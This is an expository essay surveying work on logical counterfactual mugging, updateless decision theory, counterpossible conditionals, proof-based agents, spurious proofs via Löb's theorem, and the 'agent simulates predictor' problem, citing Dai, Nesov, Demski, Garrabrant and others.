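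Non-vacuists usually keep the standard account but add impossible worlds to it. In some of these worlds the 10,001st digit is even and you pay, and in others it is even and you refuse. Omega's question has an answer if you do the same thing in all the closest ones, but it is hard to say which are closest. *Counterpossible Conditionals*, a chapter by Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, adopts the principle that any possible world is closer to a possible world than any impossible one. That doesn't help Omega, because every world with an even 10,001st digit is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes the ordering of impossible worlds as quite open.

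Some impossible conditions are easier to reason about than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hartry Field, who thought that nothing sensible could be said about how things would differ if there were no number 17, because we have no idea what mathematics would replace ours. Mathematicians can say much more about what would follow if the axiom of choice were false, because they have studied set theory without it. Nobody has a rival arithmetic in which one remote digit of pi is different, so in this respect changing the digit seems more like removing the number 17.

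Decision theorists also need an answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, defends functional decision theory, a successor to Dai's updateless theory. It acknowledges that a full statement of the theory requires conditionals whose antecedents are logically impossible, and that these conditionals cannot all be trivially true. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of such conditionals.

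The part of the philosophical debate most useful to Omega is about a wrong answer to a sum. Suppose someone asks you what 5 + 7 is and you answer 11. It seems that your answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13, but Williamson argues that it would have been right. If 5 + 7 were 13, then subtracting 1 from both sides, 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. You gave 0 right answers, so you would have given 1. Berto and colleagues respond that this argument keeps the usual rules for subtracting 1 from both sides, and that whether to keep them depends on the context. We keep them in a mathematical proof, but have no reason to when we ask how you would have done in a quiz if 5 + 7 were 13.

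Omega faces the same choice with the digit. If it holds your program's calculation of pi fixed, you will still find that the digit is odd. If it lets that calculation change and holds the rest of you fixed, it makes Nesov's edit. The obscure agent wins because Omega has held fixed a calculation that it meant to change. On this account, Dai is right that your source code alone does not determine what you would do if the digit were even, but Omega can settle the question by specifying which facts it holds fixed.

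## Does it make sense to care about logically impossible worlds?

Suppose Omega has specified what it holds fixed, so that its question about you has an answer. You have proved that the digit is even, and Omega asks for $100. Paying benefits you only in a world where the digit is odd, and no such world was ever possible. It seems reasonable to keep your money, because there is nobody for the payment to help. The best argument for paying starts from an agent that hasn't calculated the digit.

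### The successor argument

cousin_it sets out this argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. It assumes that an agent should do whatever it would have committed itself to doing in advance. One way to commit yourself is to write a program that will act in your place. So imagine an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face Omega, and its winnings and losses will go to the AI that wrote it.

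1. The AI has one thing to decide about the mugging, which is whether the successor pays if Omega asks.
2. If the successor would pay, the AI wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the successor would refuse, the AI wins and loses nothing.
3. Writing a successor that pays therefore amounts to accepting a bet on those terms. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so an AI that is willing to bet on digits at all should accept it.
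4. The successor must then pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

If this is right, the AI needs a logical prior that its creator wrote into it and has to follow it forever. cousin_it found this startling and asked if there was any way to avoid this conclusion.

One participant in an earlier discussion challenged the first step, arguing that the AI can refer to the digit without knowing it, so it could tell the successor to look up the digit and choose accordingly. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so "pay if asked" already depends on the digit as much as any instruction could. The participant accepted this but still thought the successor should refuse, because once Omega asks, the successor knows that the odd case doesn't exist. The successor does know this by then, but the AI has to decide what to tell the successor before knowing the digit.

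The assumption about commitments is easier to question. A reader asked if anyone had proved that agents who do what they would have committed to always fare better than others. Nobody could have proved this, because a world might punish agents for following that rule, and no strategy is best in every possible world. Another commenter thought the rule was still much better than the alternatives, even if it wasn't provably ideal.

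The argument also concerns what an AI should build, which may differ from what you should do once you have a proof. A commenter on cousin_it's post thought logical priors were very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?" but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself. In *Coherent Care*, Demski makes a related distinction between an adviser and a designer. The adviser considers what an agent knows at a single moment, and would tell the successor to keep its $100. The designer evaluates a whole decision procedure by its average result in the problem, which is better if the procedure pays.

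Demski prefers the designer's view, partly because an agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose, and good advice shouldn't put them in conflict. But an updateless design needs a prior, and Demski leaves open which mathematical truths that prior should include. The designer's view therefore supports paying only if the prior leaves the digit uncertain.

### Paperclips and staples

cousin_it was responding to a problem that Dai posed in 2012. You want to make as many paperclips as possible and care about nothing else. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and given it to an agent that cares only about staples. You check the digit and Omega is right.

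The staples maximizer now asks you to hand over control. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other. The table shows how many paperclips you could have expected then, with even odds on the digit.

| | Rival would hand over | Rival would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| You would hand over | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| You would keep control | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |

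If you both hand over control, you can expect ten billion times as many paperclips as if you both keep it. But whatever your rival would do, you get another 5 × 10⁹ paperclips by keeping control, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The deal makes sense only if you expect your rival's choice to match yours. You therefore have to judge what it would have done in an impossible world, and it has to make the same judgment about you. Dai thought a solution should supply these judgments, whereas in the mugging, the problem statement has to include how Omega makes its prediction.

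Nesov replied that players who coordinate can use anything they both know. If a coin had decided who got control, the two possible players would have seen different results, and they would have to set those results aside to agree on a plan. But both players can calculate the digit and learn from it that the universe with 10²⁰ paperclips doesn't exist. Your rival can't offer you those paperclips, so once you know you have won, you have nothing to gain from a deal.

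Dai asked whether you would accept if, before you could calculate the digit, Omega offered to replace you with an AI that would later hand over control. If your rival would do the same, accepting raises your expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹, so you would seem to have little reason to refuse. But if you would accept, keeping control later is not reflectively consistent. Nesov changed sides several times and at one point admitted not knowing how to think about such decisions.

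Another reader thought you should hand over control for a reason unrelated to impossible worlds. If there are very many universes, the same game is probably going on in many of them, with the roles reversed in about half. If you hand over control, staples maximizers that reason as you do will hand over control in those universes, which will produce real paperclips. Nesov agreed that this would be a good reason if you couldn't separate your game from the others, but thought the problem should then be restated to include them.

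Dai was thinking of a practical case in which two people are building an AI together and disagree about its goals. They can decide now how much weight to give each person's wishes, or let the AI decide later, when it knows how powerful it is and how efficiently it can satisfy each of them. Weights chosen now will probably look wrong later. But if they wait, the person whom the facts favor may no longer have a reason to compromise.

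### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

A powerful enough successor will find the millionth digit as obvious as we find 2 + 2 = 4. cousin_it therefore asked whether we should accept bargains that help copies of ourselves in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

The successor argument doesn't require this of an AI whose creator can add. Such a creator would never have wanted to commit to paying, just as with 1 = 1. The argument depends on how likely the winning result seemed to the creator, however obvious the fact is to the successor.

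The successor argument runs into trouble because the creator may have had a creator too. Suppose that A can't add and writes B, which can add but can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, and that B writes C, which can do both. C should pay when the coin is that digit, because B would have wanted it to. By the same argument, B should pay when the coin is a sum that A couldn't do, and B would want C to keep this commitment. Dai asked how far back we are supposed to go, and what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. People who write AIs know that 1 + 1 = 2, so their AIs can refuse to pay, but only if we ignore the time before those people learned to add, and the successor argument doesn't tell us whether we may do that.

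### Can you care about a statement?

Nesov objected to logical priors for a different reason, arguing that caring about statements is a category mistake (a "type error", in programming terms). A statement such as "the millionth digit is odd" is part of an agent's map of the world, and the agent cares about the things the map describes, which could include abstract structures as well as physical things. Nesov allowed that an agent might have a prior over such structures and use statements to describe them, but the weights would belong to the structures rather than the statements.

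Euclid's parallel postulate is true in some geometries and false in others, so you could replace weights on the postulate with weights on geometries. This doesn't work for the millionth digit of pi, which is the same in every structure that obeys the usual axioms of arithmetic. If weights can go only on structures, no structure can be assigned the half of your weight that you gave to the wrong parity. Some later proposals put weights on inconsistent theories, but those don't describe any structure either.

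Nesov's objection doesn't seem to apply to the AI in the successor argument, because that AI cares about money rather than statements and uses its odds on the digit to decide whether to bet. The AI is uncertain about the digit, but its successor isn't, so if the successor keeps the same odds, they no longer measure what it believes. They can only measure how much it cares about each case, as cousin_it recognised in calling them "logical degrees of caring", and Nesov's objection does apply to these.

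In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai has since explained why ordinary updatelessness is easier to accept. Perhaps all possible worlds exist, in which case seeing tails tells you only which kind of world you are in, and you have no reason to stop caring about the others. But it seems to make no sense to suppose that all impossible worlds exist too. Philosophers who use impossible worlds to interpret conditionals don't have to think that anyone should care what happens in them.

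You could also care about worlds that you don't believe in. The post mentions this option but dismisses it as a formal trick, because people don't care about things unless they feel on some level that they are real. That may be true of people, but a programmer could give an AI any weights for how much it cares about each world. It is harder to say why the programmer, or the AI, should think those weights are good.

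*Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* tentatively traces logical updatelessness to a view about what an agent is. If you think of yourself as an algorithm that runs in many possible worlds, rather than a physical thing in the real one, you might sensibly follow a policy that ignores even the fact that the first digit of pi is odd. DiGiovanni finds this "pretty bizarre" and thinks it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to describe physical processes.

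### Original or altered copy?

You may have a reason to pay even if you give impossible worlds no weight. In a comment on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), the post that introduced the logical version, Dai suggested that the puzzle might be about an agent's uncertainty about its own program. If Omega predicts you by running an edited copy of you, you would be unsure after seeing an even result whether you are the original or the copy.

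The original gets an even result only if the digit is even, and the copy only if it is odd, so getting an even result doesn't change your odds on the digit. Paying is still worth $4,950, as long as the copy cares about the original's money.

Nesov later described this uncertainty differently. Having a program's source code doesn't mean you know what it will do, so an agent can be certain which program it is but uncertain what that program will output.

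Dai's reading also explains why you shouldn't pay if Omega asks you to because 2 + 2 = 4. Paying would make sense only if you thought there was more than a 1 in 101 chance that 2 + 2 is not 4 and that Omega has altered you so you don't notice.

Cooper and colleagues study this kind of reasoning in ordinary prediction problems. They show that an agent judging its actions only by their effects can arrive at the policy that is best in advance, if it has suitable beliefs about whether it is a simulation. Their methods require the predictor's behavior to vary continuously with the probability that the agent will take an action. A predictor that rewards you only if you are completely certain to pay doesn't meet this condition. For some discontinuous problems like this, no reasonable way of assigning beliefs about being a simulation always works. They don't consider predictors that alter an agent's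 arithmetic, so their results support Dai's idea only by analogy.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers a rule that predictors may imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary. Every agent could then use this reasoning, so it could update on everything it learned and still have the information it needed to choose well. Demski leans towards a more general standard, which also lets predictors imagine agents that mistake the imagined situation for the real one. An agent that is sure it is real can't use Dai's argument, so updatelessness would still matter under this standard.

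A more recent version tries to do without Omega's edits. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests that someone who has calculated a digit of pi could think "I might be wrong about this logical fact". You can't verify a long calculation all at once. But ordinary doubt usually won't be enough, because the chance of a mistake would again have to be more than 1 in 101.

Another commenter replied by quoting a 2023 draft report by Martín Soto on the familiar problem of deciding which part of a calculation Omega should falsify. The post's author thought this was only a technical difficulty, since some part of the calculation must compute the parity.

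Dai's reading doesn't apply if Omega predicts you without running a copy. Omega might read your program and find a short proof of what you would do. It might also have made its prediction yesterday, before anyone could calculate the digit. If you then calculate that the digit is even, you can be confident that you are the original and that nobody has altered you.

### Steering the predictor

If you only want to influence Omega's prediction, you don't need to suspect that you are a copy. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the 2018 post that compared the transparent and obscure agents, concludes that these problems are more about controlling the predictor's computation than caring about impossible worlds. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* similarly regards talk of what would happen "if the digit were even" as shorthand for a model of Omega's reasoning. Omega and its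 reasoning are real even if it is impossible for the digit to be even.

This gives you a reason to be a payer even if you know that the digit is odd. Omega will work out what you would do if the digit were even, and you will get a real $10,000 if it concludes that you would pay. You want Omega to reach that conclusion, just as you might want a bank to conclude that your credit is good.

An agent that thinks this way doesn't have to avoid learning. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which Omega pays you $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided you would pay $1 if it were 0. You can first look at a hint, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time.

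If you ignore the hint and always pay, you gain an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. If you pay only when the hint is 1, you get nothing half the time and gain an average of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 the other half. Your overall average is then 62.5 cents, so using the hint is better.

This assumes that Omega keeps the hint fixed when it imagines a different bit. Suppose instead that Omega also imagines the hint as 0 whenever it imagines the bit as 0. If you pay only when the hint is 1, Omega always predicts that you would refuse, and you never get the $2. You still pay $1 whenever the hint is 1 and the bit is 0, which happens one time in eight, so you lose 12.5 cents on average. You would do better to ignore the hint and always pay.

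The general advice is to learn everything Omega will hold fixed, and then choose your policy. The post proves this for ordinary probabilities and suggests it carries over to mathematics, though the proof doesn't quite apply there. If Omega changes only one digit of pi, you can use the rest of what you know. But to follow this advice, you need to know how Omega makes its prediction.

The outcome also depends on when Omega's imagined history starts. If you know that the digit is odd, you might rewrite yourself to pay whenever you detect that Omega has changed your calculation. This works if Omega predicts the rewritten version. But Omega might start its imagined history earlier and suppose that you found an even digit before the game and rewrote yourself to refuse, in which case you would get nothing.

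Chris Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) describes a game in which people who pay do better whether a digit is even or odd. Omega asks you for $100 in both cases, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid in the other case. You end up with $9,900 if you always pay and nothing if you never do. Leong takes this to suggest that it is a mistake to consider only the case you are actually in.

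Demski replied that you could pay in Leong's game only because paying makes you better off in the actual case, and still refuse to pay in the mugging. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls problems like Leong's game *all-upside*, because the agent that makes the choice also gets the benefit. The mugging is *mixed-upside*, because the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

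Steering can do even better than always paying in Leong's game. Omega predicts how you would respond to an input that represents the other parity. If you already know that the digit is even, your best policy is to pay on "odd" and refuse on "even". You then influence the prediction, win the full $10,000 and keep your $100.

In the mugging, the same reasoning leads you to refuse once you know the digit is even, because Omega pays nothing in that case and a favorable prediction is worthless to you. You would pay only if you had fixed your policy earlier or rewritten yourself to follow it. *Doubts about Updatelessness* accepts that such methods can handle the hard cases, but doesn't regard them as a principled solution.

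Demski also suggested a version without a superhuman predictor. Alice and Bob play the card game in which Alice does best on average by never showing her card, but a calculation that neither can do in advance determines which card she gets. Bob only needs to know how Alice plays, so he doesn't have to work out what would follow if mathematics were different. Leong doubted that Alice would have a reason to hide a low card in a single game unless Bob was good at predicting her.

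Suppose he is, and Alice has a low card. Hiding it will cost her 25 cents, and the calculation could never have given her the high card that would have made hiding worthwhile. Unless Bob imagines her in great detail, she can be sure she isn't a copy in his mind, and she can't gain anything by influencing what he thinks she would do with a low card. She can still hide it because she decided on that policy before the deal, but if she is choosing only now, she has to give weight to an impossible deal to justify hiding it.

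## Why can't an agent that knows all of logic be updateless about it?

The successor argument works because the AI that writes the successor can't calculate the digit. But the usual mathematical model of an updateless agent is never uncertain about the digit, because its prior is an ordinary probability function, which makes it certain of all mathematics before it has observed anything.

### An agent that was never in doubt

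Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi, which is 8. The definition of pi and the axioms of arithmetic settle this, so "the 10,000th digit is even" is a theorem. A coherent probability function gives every theorem a probability of 1, so the agent's prior gives "even" a probability of 1 and "odd" a probability of 0. By that prior, the policy of paying is worth

10,000 × 0 − 100 × 1 = −$100.

Refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. An updateless agent decides using its initial beliefs, ignoring what it has learned since, but this agent's initial beliefs already include the digit.

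The same agent pays in the original mugging. Logic doesn't determine how a coin lands, so a coherent prior can give heads and tails one half each, and paying has the usual expected value of $4,950. The agent is therefore fully updateless about everything it learns by observation, and it has nothing to learn by calculation because it already knows all of logic.

This agent is also reflectively consistent. The AI in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* wants its successor to pay because it starts out unsure of the digit. A logically omniscient AI with the same task would write a successor that refuses, and no version of the agent would ever want another version to act differently. Reflective consistency is the main argument for updatelessness, and it gives this agent no reason to pay.

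You could object that no real agent knows all of logic. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski notes that no computable probability distribution can be coherent with respect to first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. Any program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements has to give some weight to possibilities that contradict themselves, and the consistent possibilities get a total weight of zero. This can happen without the program believing a contradiction, because it can't see all the consequences of what it believes and so still allows some possibilities that logic rules out.

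Demski had hoped to deal with this through a sequence of probability distributions that become more logically consistent as the agent thinks. Bets on logical coins prevent this approach from working, because a logically updateless agent has to keep using an early, inconsistent distribution after it has better ones. Demski would rather give up logical consistency than reflective consistency when the two conflict.

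### Agents that search for proofs

An agent doesn't need probabilities to make decisions. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), cousin_it, whose name is Vladimir Slepnev, describes a *proof-based agent*, which acts only on what it can prove. The world is a program that runs the agent's program and returns a utility, and the agent has the source code of both. It chooses as follows:

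1. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if my action is *a*, then my utility is *u*".
2. Among the statements it has proved, it finds the one with the highest *u*.
3. It takes the action *a* in that statement.

cousin_it's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take a second box as well, which holds $1,000. In the world program, the prediction and the choice are both calls to the agent's program. There are short proofs that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

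The agent never takes both boxes, so the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars" is true, because anything follows from a false condition. But the agent can't prove this statement if its axioms are consistent. If it found a proof, it would take both boxes and get $1,000, so the axioms would have proved something false about a calculation that anyone can check. A commenter worked out that the agent can't use the same argument to prove in advance that it will take only one box, because it would first have to prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

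When this agent faces the logical mugging, the world program calculates the 10,000th digit and returns what the agent wins or loses. The table shows what the agent can prove.

| Search limit | If I pay | If I refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short to settle the digit | Either −$100 or $10,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| Long enough to settle the digit | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

With a short limit, the agent can prove that refusing yields $0, because that is true whether the digit is odd or even. It can't prove a single figure for paying without proving the digit's parity, so it refuses, based on the only payoff it can prove. It never considers the even odds that give paying an expected value of $4,950, and would still refuse if the prize were a billion dollars and the payment were one cent. With a long limit, the agent proves that the digit is even and refuses for the same reason as the omniscient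 agent, and it doesn't pay at any limit in between.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that chooses among whole policies. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the current outcome. Its proof search has no length limit, so it always determines the digit. They point out that such an algorithm can find the best policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome, which is a problem whenever chance is involved.

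For an ordinary coin, the programmer can solve this by having the world program return the average of the two outcomes, much as Dai's agent averages over two runs. The agent can then prove that paying yields 4,950. The programmer could do the same for the digit by giving each parity a probability of one half. But an agent that always keeps those odds will also accept the straight bet without calculating the digit. Searching longer doesn't solve the problem either, and in the problem "agent simulates predictor" it can leave an agent worse off.

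### Five dollars or ten

A proof-based agent can't prove that an action it rejects would have earned a lot, because it would then take the action. But it may prove that the action would have earned very little. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out this danger.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent searches for a proof of what each choice would yield, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more to it.

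The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which says that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof.
2. P makes $5 look better than $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and anything follows from a false condition.
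4. So if P is provable, P is true. The axioms can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem they prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

This is called a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that it would get nothing if it took them, and it could prove this only because it turns down the $10. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof will still be valid.

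The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. An agent that tried the shortest proofs first would take the $10, since it can easily see from the world program what each choice yields. But if someone makes the world program harder to follow without changing what it does, the shortest proof may be spurious.

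*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that a related version of the argument works only if the agent knows the order in which it will find proofs. For example, it has to know that it would find a proof that the $10 yields $0 before any proof that the $10 yields $10.

Nesov suggested a remedy known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares its options, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take a certain action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, it never finds one, so it can't show that the $10 is worthless by first proving that it won't take the $10. For a simple class of agents that know their search order, Benson-Tilsen proves that only this strategy or an equivalent one guarantees the best choice. But the strategy seems to require the agent to undermine its self-knowledge,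 and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could delete it.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. In a comment on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a reader imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. If the part of the agent that supplies probabilities assigns 99% probability to each of the statements "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5", the agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent never takes action 1, so checking them for truth would not reveal the mistake.

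The same thing can happen when the probabilities come from a simulated betting market, as in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A rich trader bets that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and the bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet next time.

Another problem is that a logically omniscient agent that knows its own program is certain which action it will take. If it is certain to refuse, its expected utility given that it pays is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The calculation that gave −$100 for paying therefore assumed some way of evaluating a policy that the agent is certain not to follow. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty would solve this. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if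 a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly, even if that path is safe.

A false statement about a digit also implies every other statement, and playing chicken doesn't help here. An agent that finds a proof that it won't take the $10 can respond by taking it, but it can't change whether a digit is even or odd.

cousin_it warned that the method works only for an agent's own choices, and that an agent reasoning about another agent in this way would fail badly. Soares and Fallenstein give an example. A program always chooses "low", though "medium" would be better and "high" better still. When their algorithm tries to find the best policy for that program, it can prove that the program never chooses "medium". It follows that choosing "medium" would lead to the best outcome, so the algorithm may recommend "medium" over "high". A predictor that used this method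 to work out what you would do with a different digit would be just as unreliable.

### Handing control to a better reasoner

An agent could instead start out ignorant of most mathematics and learn more by thinking, as people do. It would then have an earlier state of uncertainty to go back to, but Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) that it still can't be updateless in the usual way.

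In the usual models, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only by observation, so it is as capable at the start as it will ever be. You can think of it as a single agent at the beginning of time that writes a table with an action for every possible observation. Its later selves look up what they have seen and take the action listed, without having to think. For the original mugging, the table needs only the instruction to pay on tails.

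An agent that learns mathematics by thinking can't write such a table, because its later selves will know things that it can't yet work out. It has to choose a program for them to run, and that program will reason better than it can. Garrabrant thinks logical updatelessness is so much harder than updatelessness about observations because the agent has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, rather than to a simple policy that it does.

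This is easy to miss in the successor argument, where the AI knows what game the successor will play and only has to decide whether the successor should pay. Suppose instead that the AI has to prepare its successor for any offer. It wants the successor to ignore the digit in a mugging and use it in a straight bet. The successor must work out which kind of offer it has received, and that may depend on a predictor's program the AI has never seen and couldn't analyse. The AI can tell the successor to do whatever the AI would have wanted, but the successor must then work out what a weaker reasoner would have wanted in a situation that reasoner couldn't have imagined.

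Garrabrant calls this kind of problem *robust delegation*, in which a limited agent has to get a more powerful one to do its bidding. People face it when they try to build an AI that learns their values or lets them correct it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that each agent has all the power in a sense, the first because it decides what to build and the second because it is much more intelligent. Garrabrant thinks the two can avoid conflict only if a single "center of control" lasts throughout. This center has to be simple enough for the first agent to follow, and the second agent has to use its greater abilities to serve it.

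The early agent also has a reason to interfere with how its later selves learn. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities, but the most promising methods for learning mathematics don't follow it. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that, by the early agent's probabilities, a later self that predictably departs from Bayes' rule will do worse on average. So the early agent will want to replace the methods that would have made its later selves good at mathematics.

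Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. They assume that how well the agent does depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy leads to the same behavior without rewriting, and so does equally well.

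They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want a result for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do but trusts how that self will decide. They prove such a result for an agent that chooses each action separately, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent can judge the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

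It isn't even clear what a policy is for an agent that learns by thinking, because working out a digit of pi doesn't give the agent a new observation for the policy to respond to. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs the agent might have. To compare policies, the agent then needs to know how likely it is to end up with each set of beliefs. But in the formal model they start from, the agent has probabilities for only a limited number of statements at any time, and a statement listing all of those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements themselves.

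## How can knowing more make an agent lose?

When nobody is predicting you, free information can't hurt, because you can always ignore it. Newcomb's problem, which the proof-based agent solved easily, shows how a predictor changes this. By the time you choose, Omega has made its prediction and either filled the opaque box or left it empty. The other box is clear and contains $1,000.

| | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
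|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Omega predicted both | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each row. The computer scientist Gary Drescher illustrates this with a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever your friend sees, they will advise you to take both. But if Omega predicts well, people who take one box leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both leave with $1,000.

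An updateless agent compares policies, so it takes one box. It would do the same in transparent Newcomb, where both boxes are clear and it can see the million. It chose its policy without regard to what it would see, and a policy of taking both boxes would have left the second box empty.

### Running the predictor

Drescher also found a version in which the updateless agent loses, which cousin_it posted in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor". In this version, Omega has too little computing power to simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute. The agent has enough power to run Omega's whole program.

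1. The agent runs Omega's program and learns what Omega predicted.
2. The prediction now has a probability of 1. The agent considers taking one box and then considers taking both, and assumes the same prediction each time.
3. With the prediction fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. Omega can't follow the agent's simulation, but it doesn't need to, because the agent will take both boxes whatever the simulation shows. Omega predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty.

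The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation was accurate, and so was Omega's prediction.

Now take an agent that uses the same decision theory but isn't powerful enough to run Omega's program. It knows that Omega predicts well, so it expects the prediction to match whatever it chooses. It therefore values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, and takes one. Omega can follow this reasoning, so it fills the box, and the weaker agent gets a thousand times as much money as the stronger one.

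The agent loses the money in step 2, where it treats the prediction as independent of its choice, although Omega made the prediction by working out how the agent chooses. The problem is consistent, since Omega predicts correctly, but a reader who noticed this step thought the problem contradicted itself, because the prediction depends on the agent's choice when we work out what Omega does, but not when we work out what the agent does.

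Ordinary updatelessness doesn't prevent this because it applies only to observations. If the agent had read the prediction on a card, it would have chosen its policy without updating on that observation. But it calculated the prediction, and it still uses everything it has calculated when choosing a policy.

The better predictor also does worse in a bargaining game of Dai's, which Dai believes Drescher simplified into the boxes problem. A person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person doesn't know how to simulate the agent but has heard that it is very good at predicting people, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

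### Stronger axioms or a longer search

It is not obvious how Omega could have a "general understanding" of an agent that can out-compute it. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the LessWrong user orthonormal, makes the idea precise using a model from cousin_it. The model separates two ways of being the stronger reasoner, so that one party can search through more proofs while the other can start from stronger axioms.

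The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. The stronger axioms are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove everything Peano arithmetic proves and also prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false.

The agent can search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. Omega searches only ZFC proofs up to some length *N*, and fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. Omega can reason about the agent as follows.

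- Suppose Omega fills the box. Omega's program runs for a limited time, so Peano arithmetic can trace every step and prove that the box is full. It then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. That is the first thing the agent looks for, so it takes both.
- Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. Peano arithmetic can prove this too, and so proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. It can't prove that either action yields more, because the agent would then take that action and get less than the proof promised. So the agent takes both.

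The agent takes both boxes in either case. Omega can know this without tracing the agent's search, and the argument is short enough for Omega to find. The argument needs ZFC because it assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Omega therefore leaves the box empty.

A commenter on the post pointed out that one could defend the agent's choice, because the agent can't prove that Omega's axioms are consistent and so has no guarantee that Omega predicts correctly. The commenter was more worried that the agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $0, but none that it yields $1,000,000.

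The agent wins if the two parties swap abilities, a case called "agent trusts predictor". The agent now searches ZFC proofs up to length *N*, and Omega searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that Omega will predict it correctly, because Omega has time to trace the agent's program and Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, it finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and Omega fills it.

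The agent or predictor that searches all proofs needs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a search will end, which no ordinary program can do. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, also by orthonormal and based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives both sides oracles. One side has ZFC and an ordinary oracle. The other has a more powerful oracle, which can tell whether a search will end even if the search uses the ordinary oracle. Its axioms are weaker, consisting of Peano arithmetic plus every true statement that all numbers pass some simple check.

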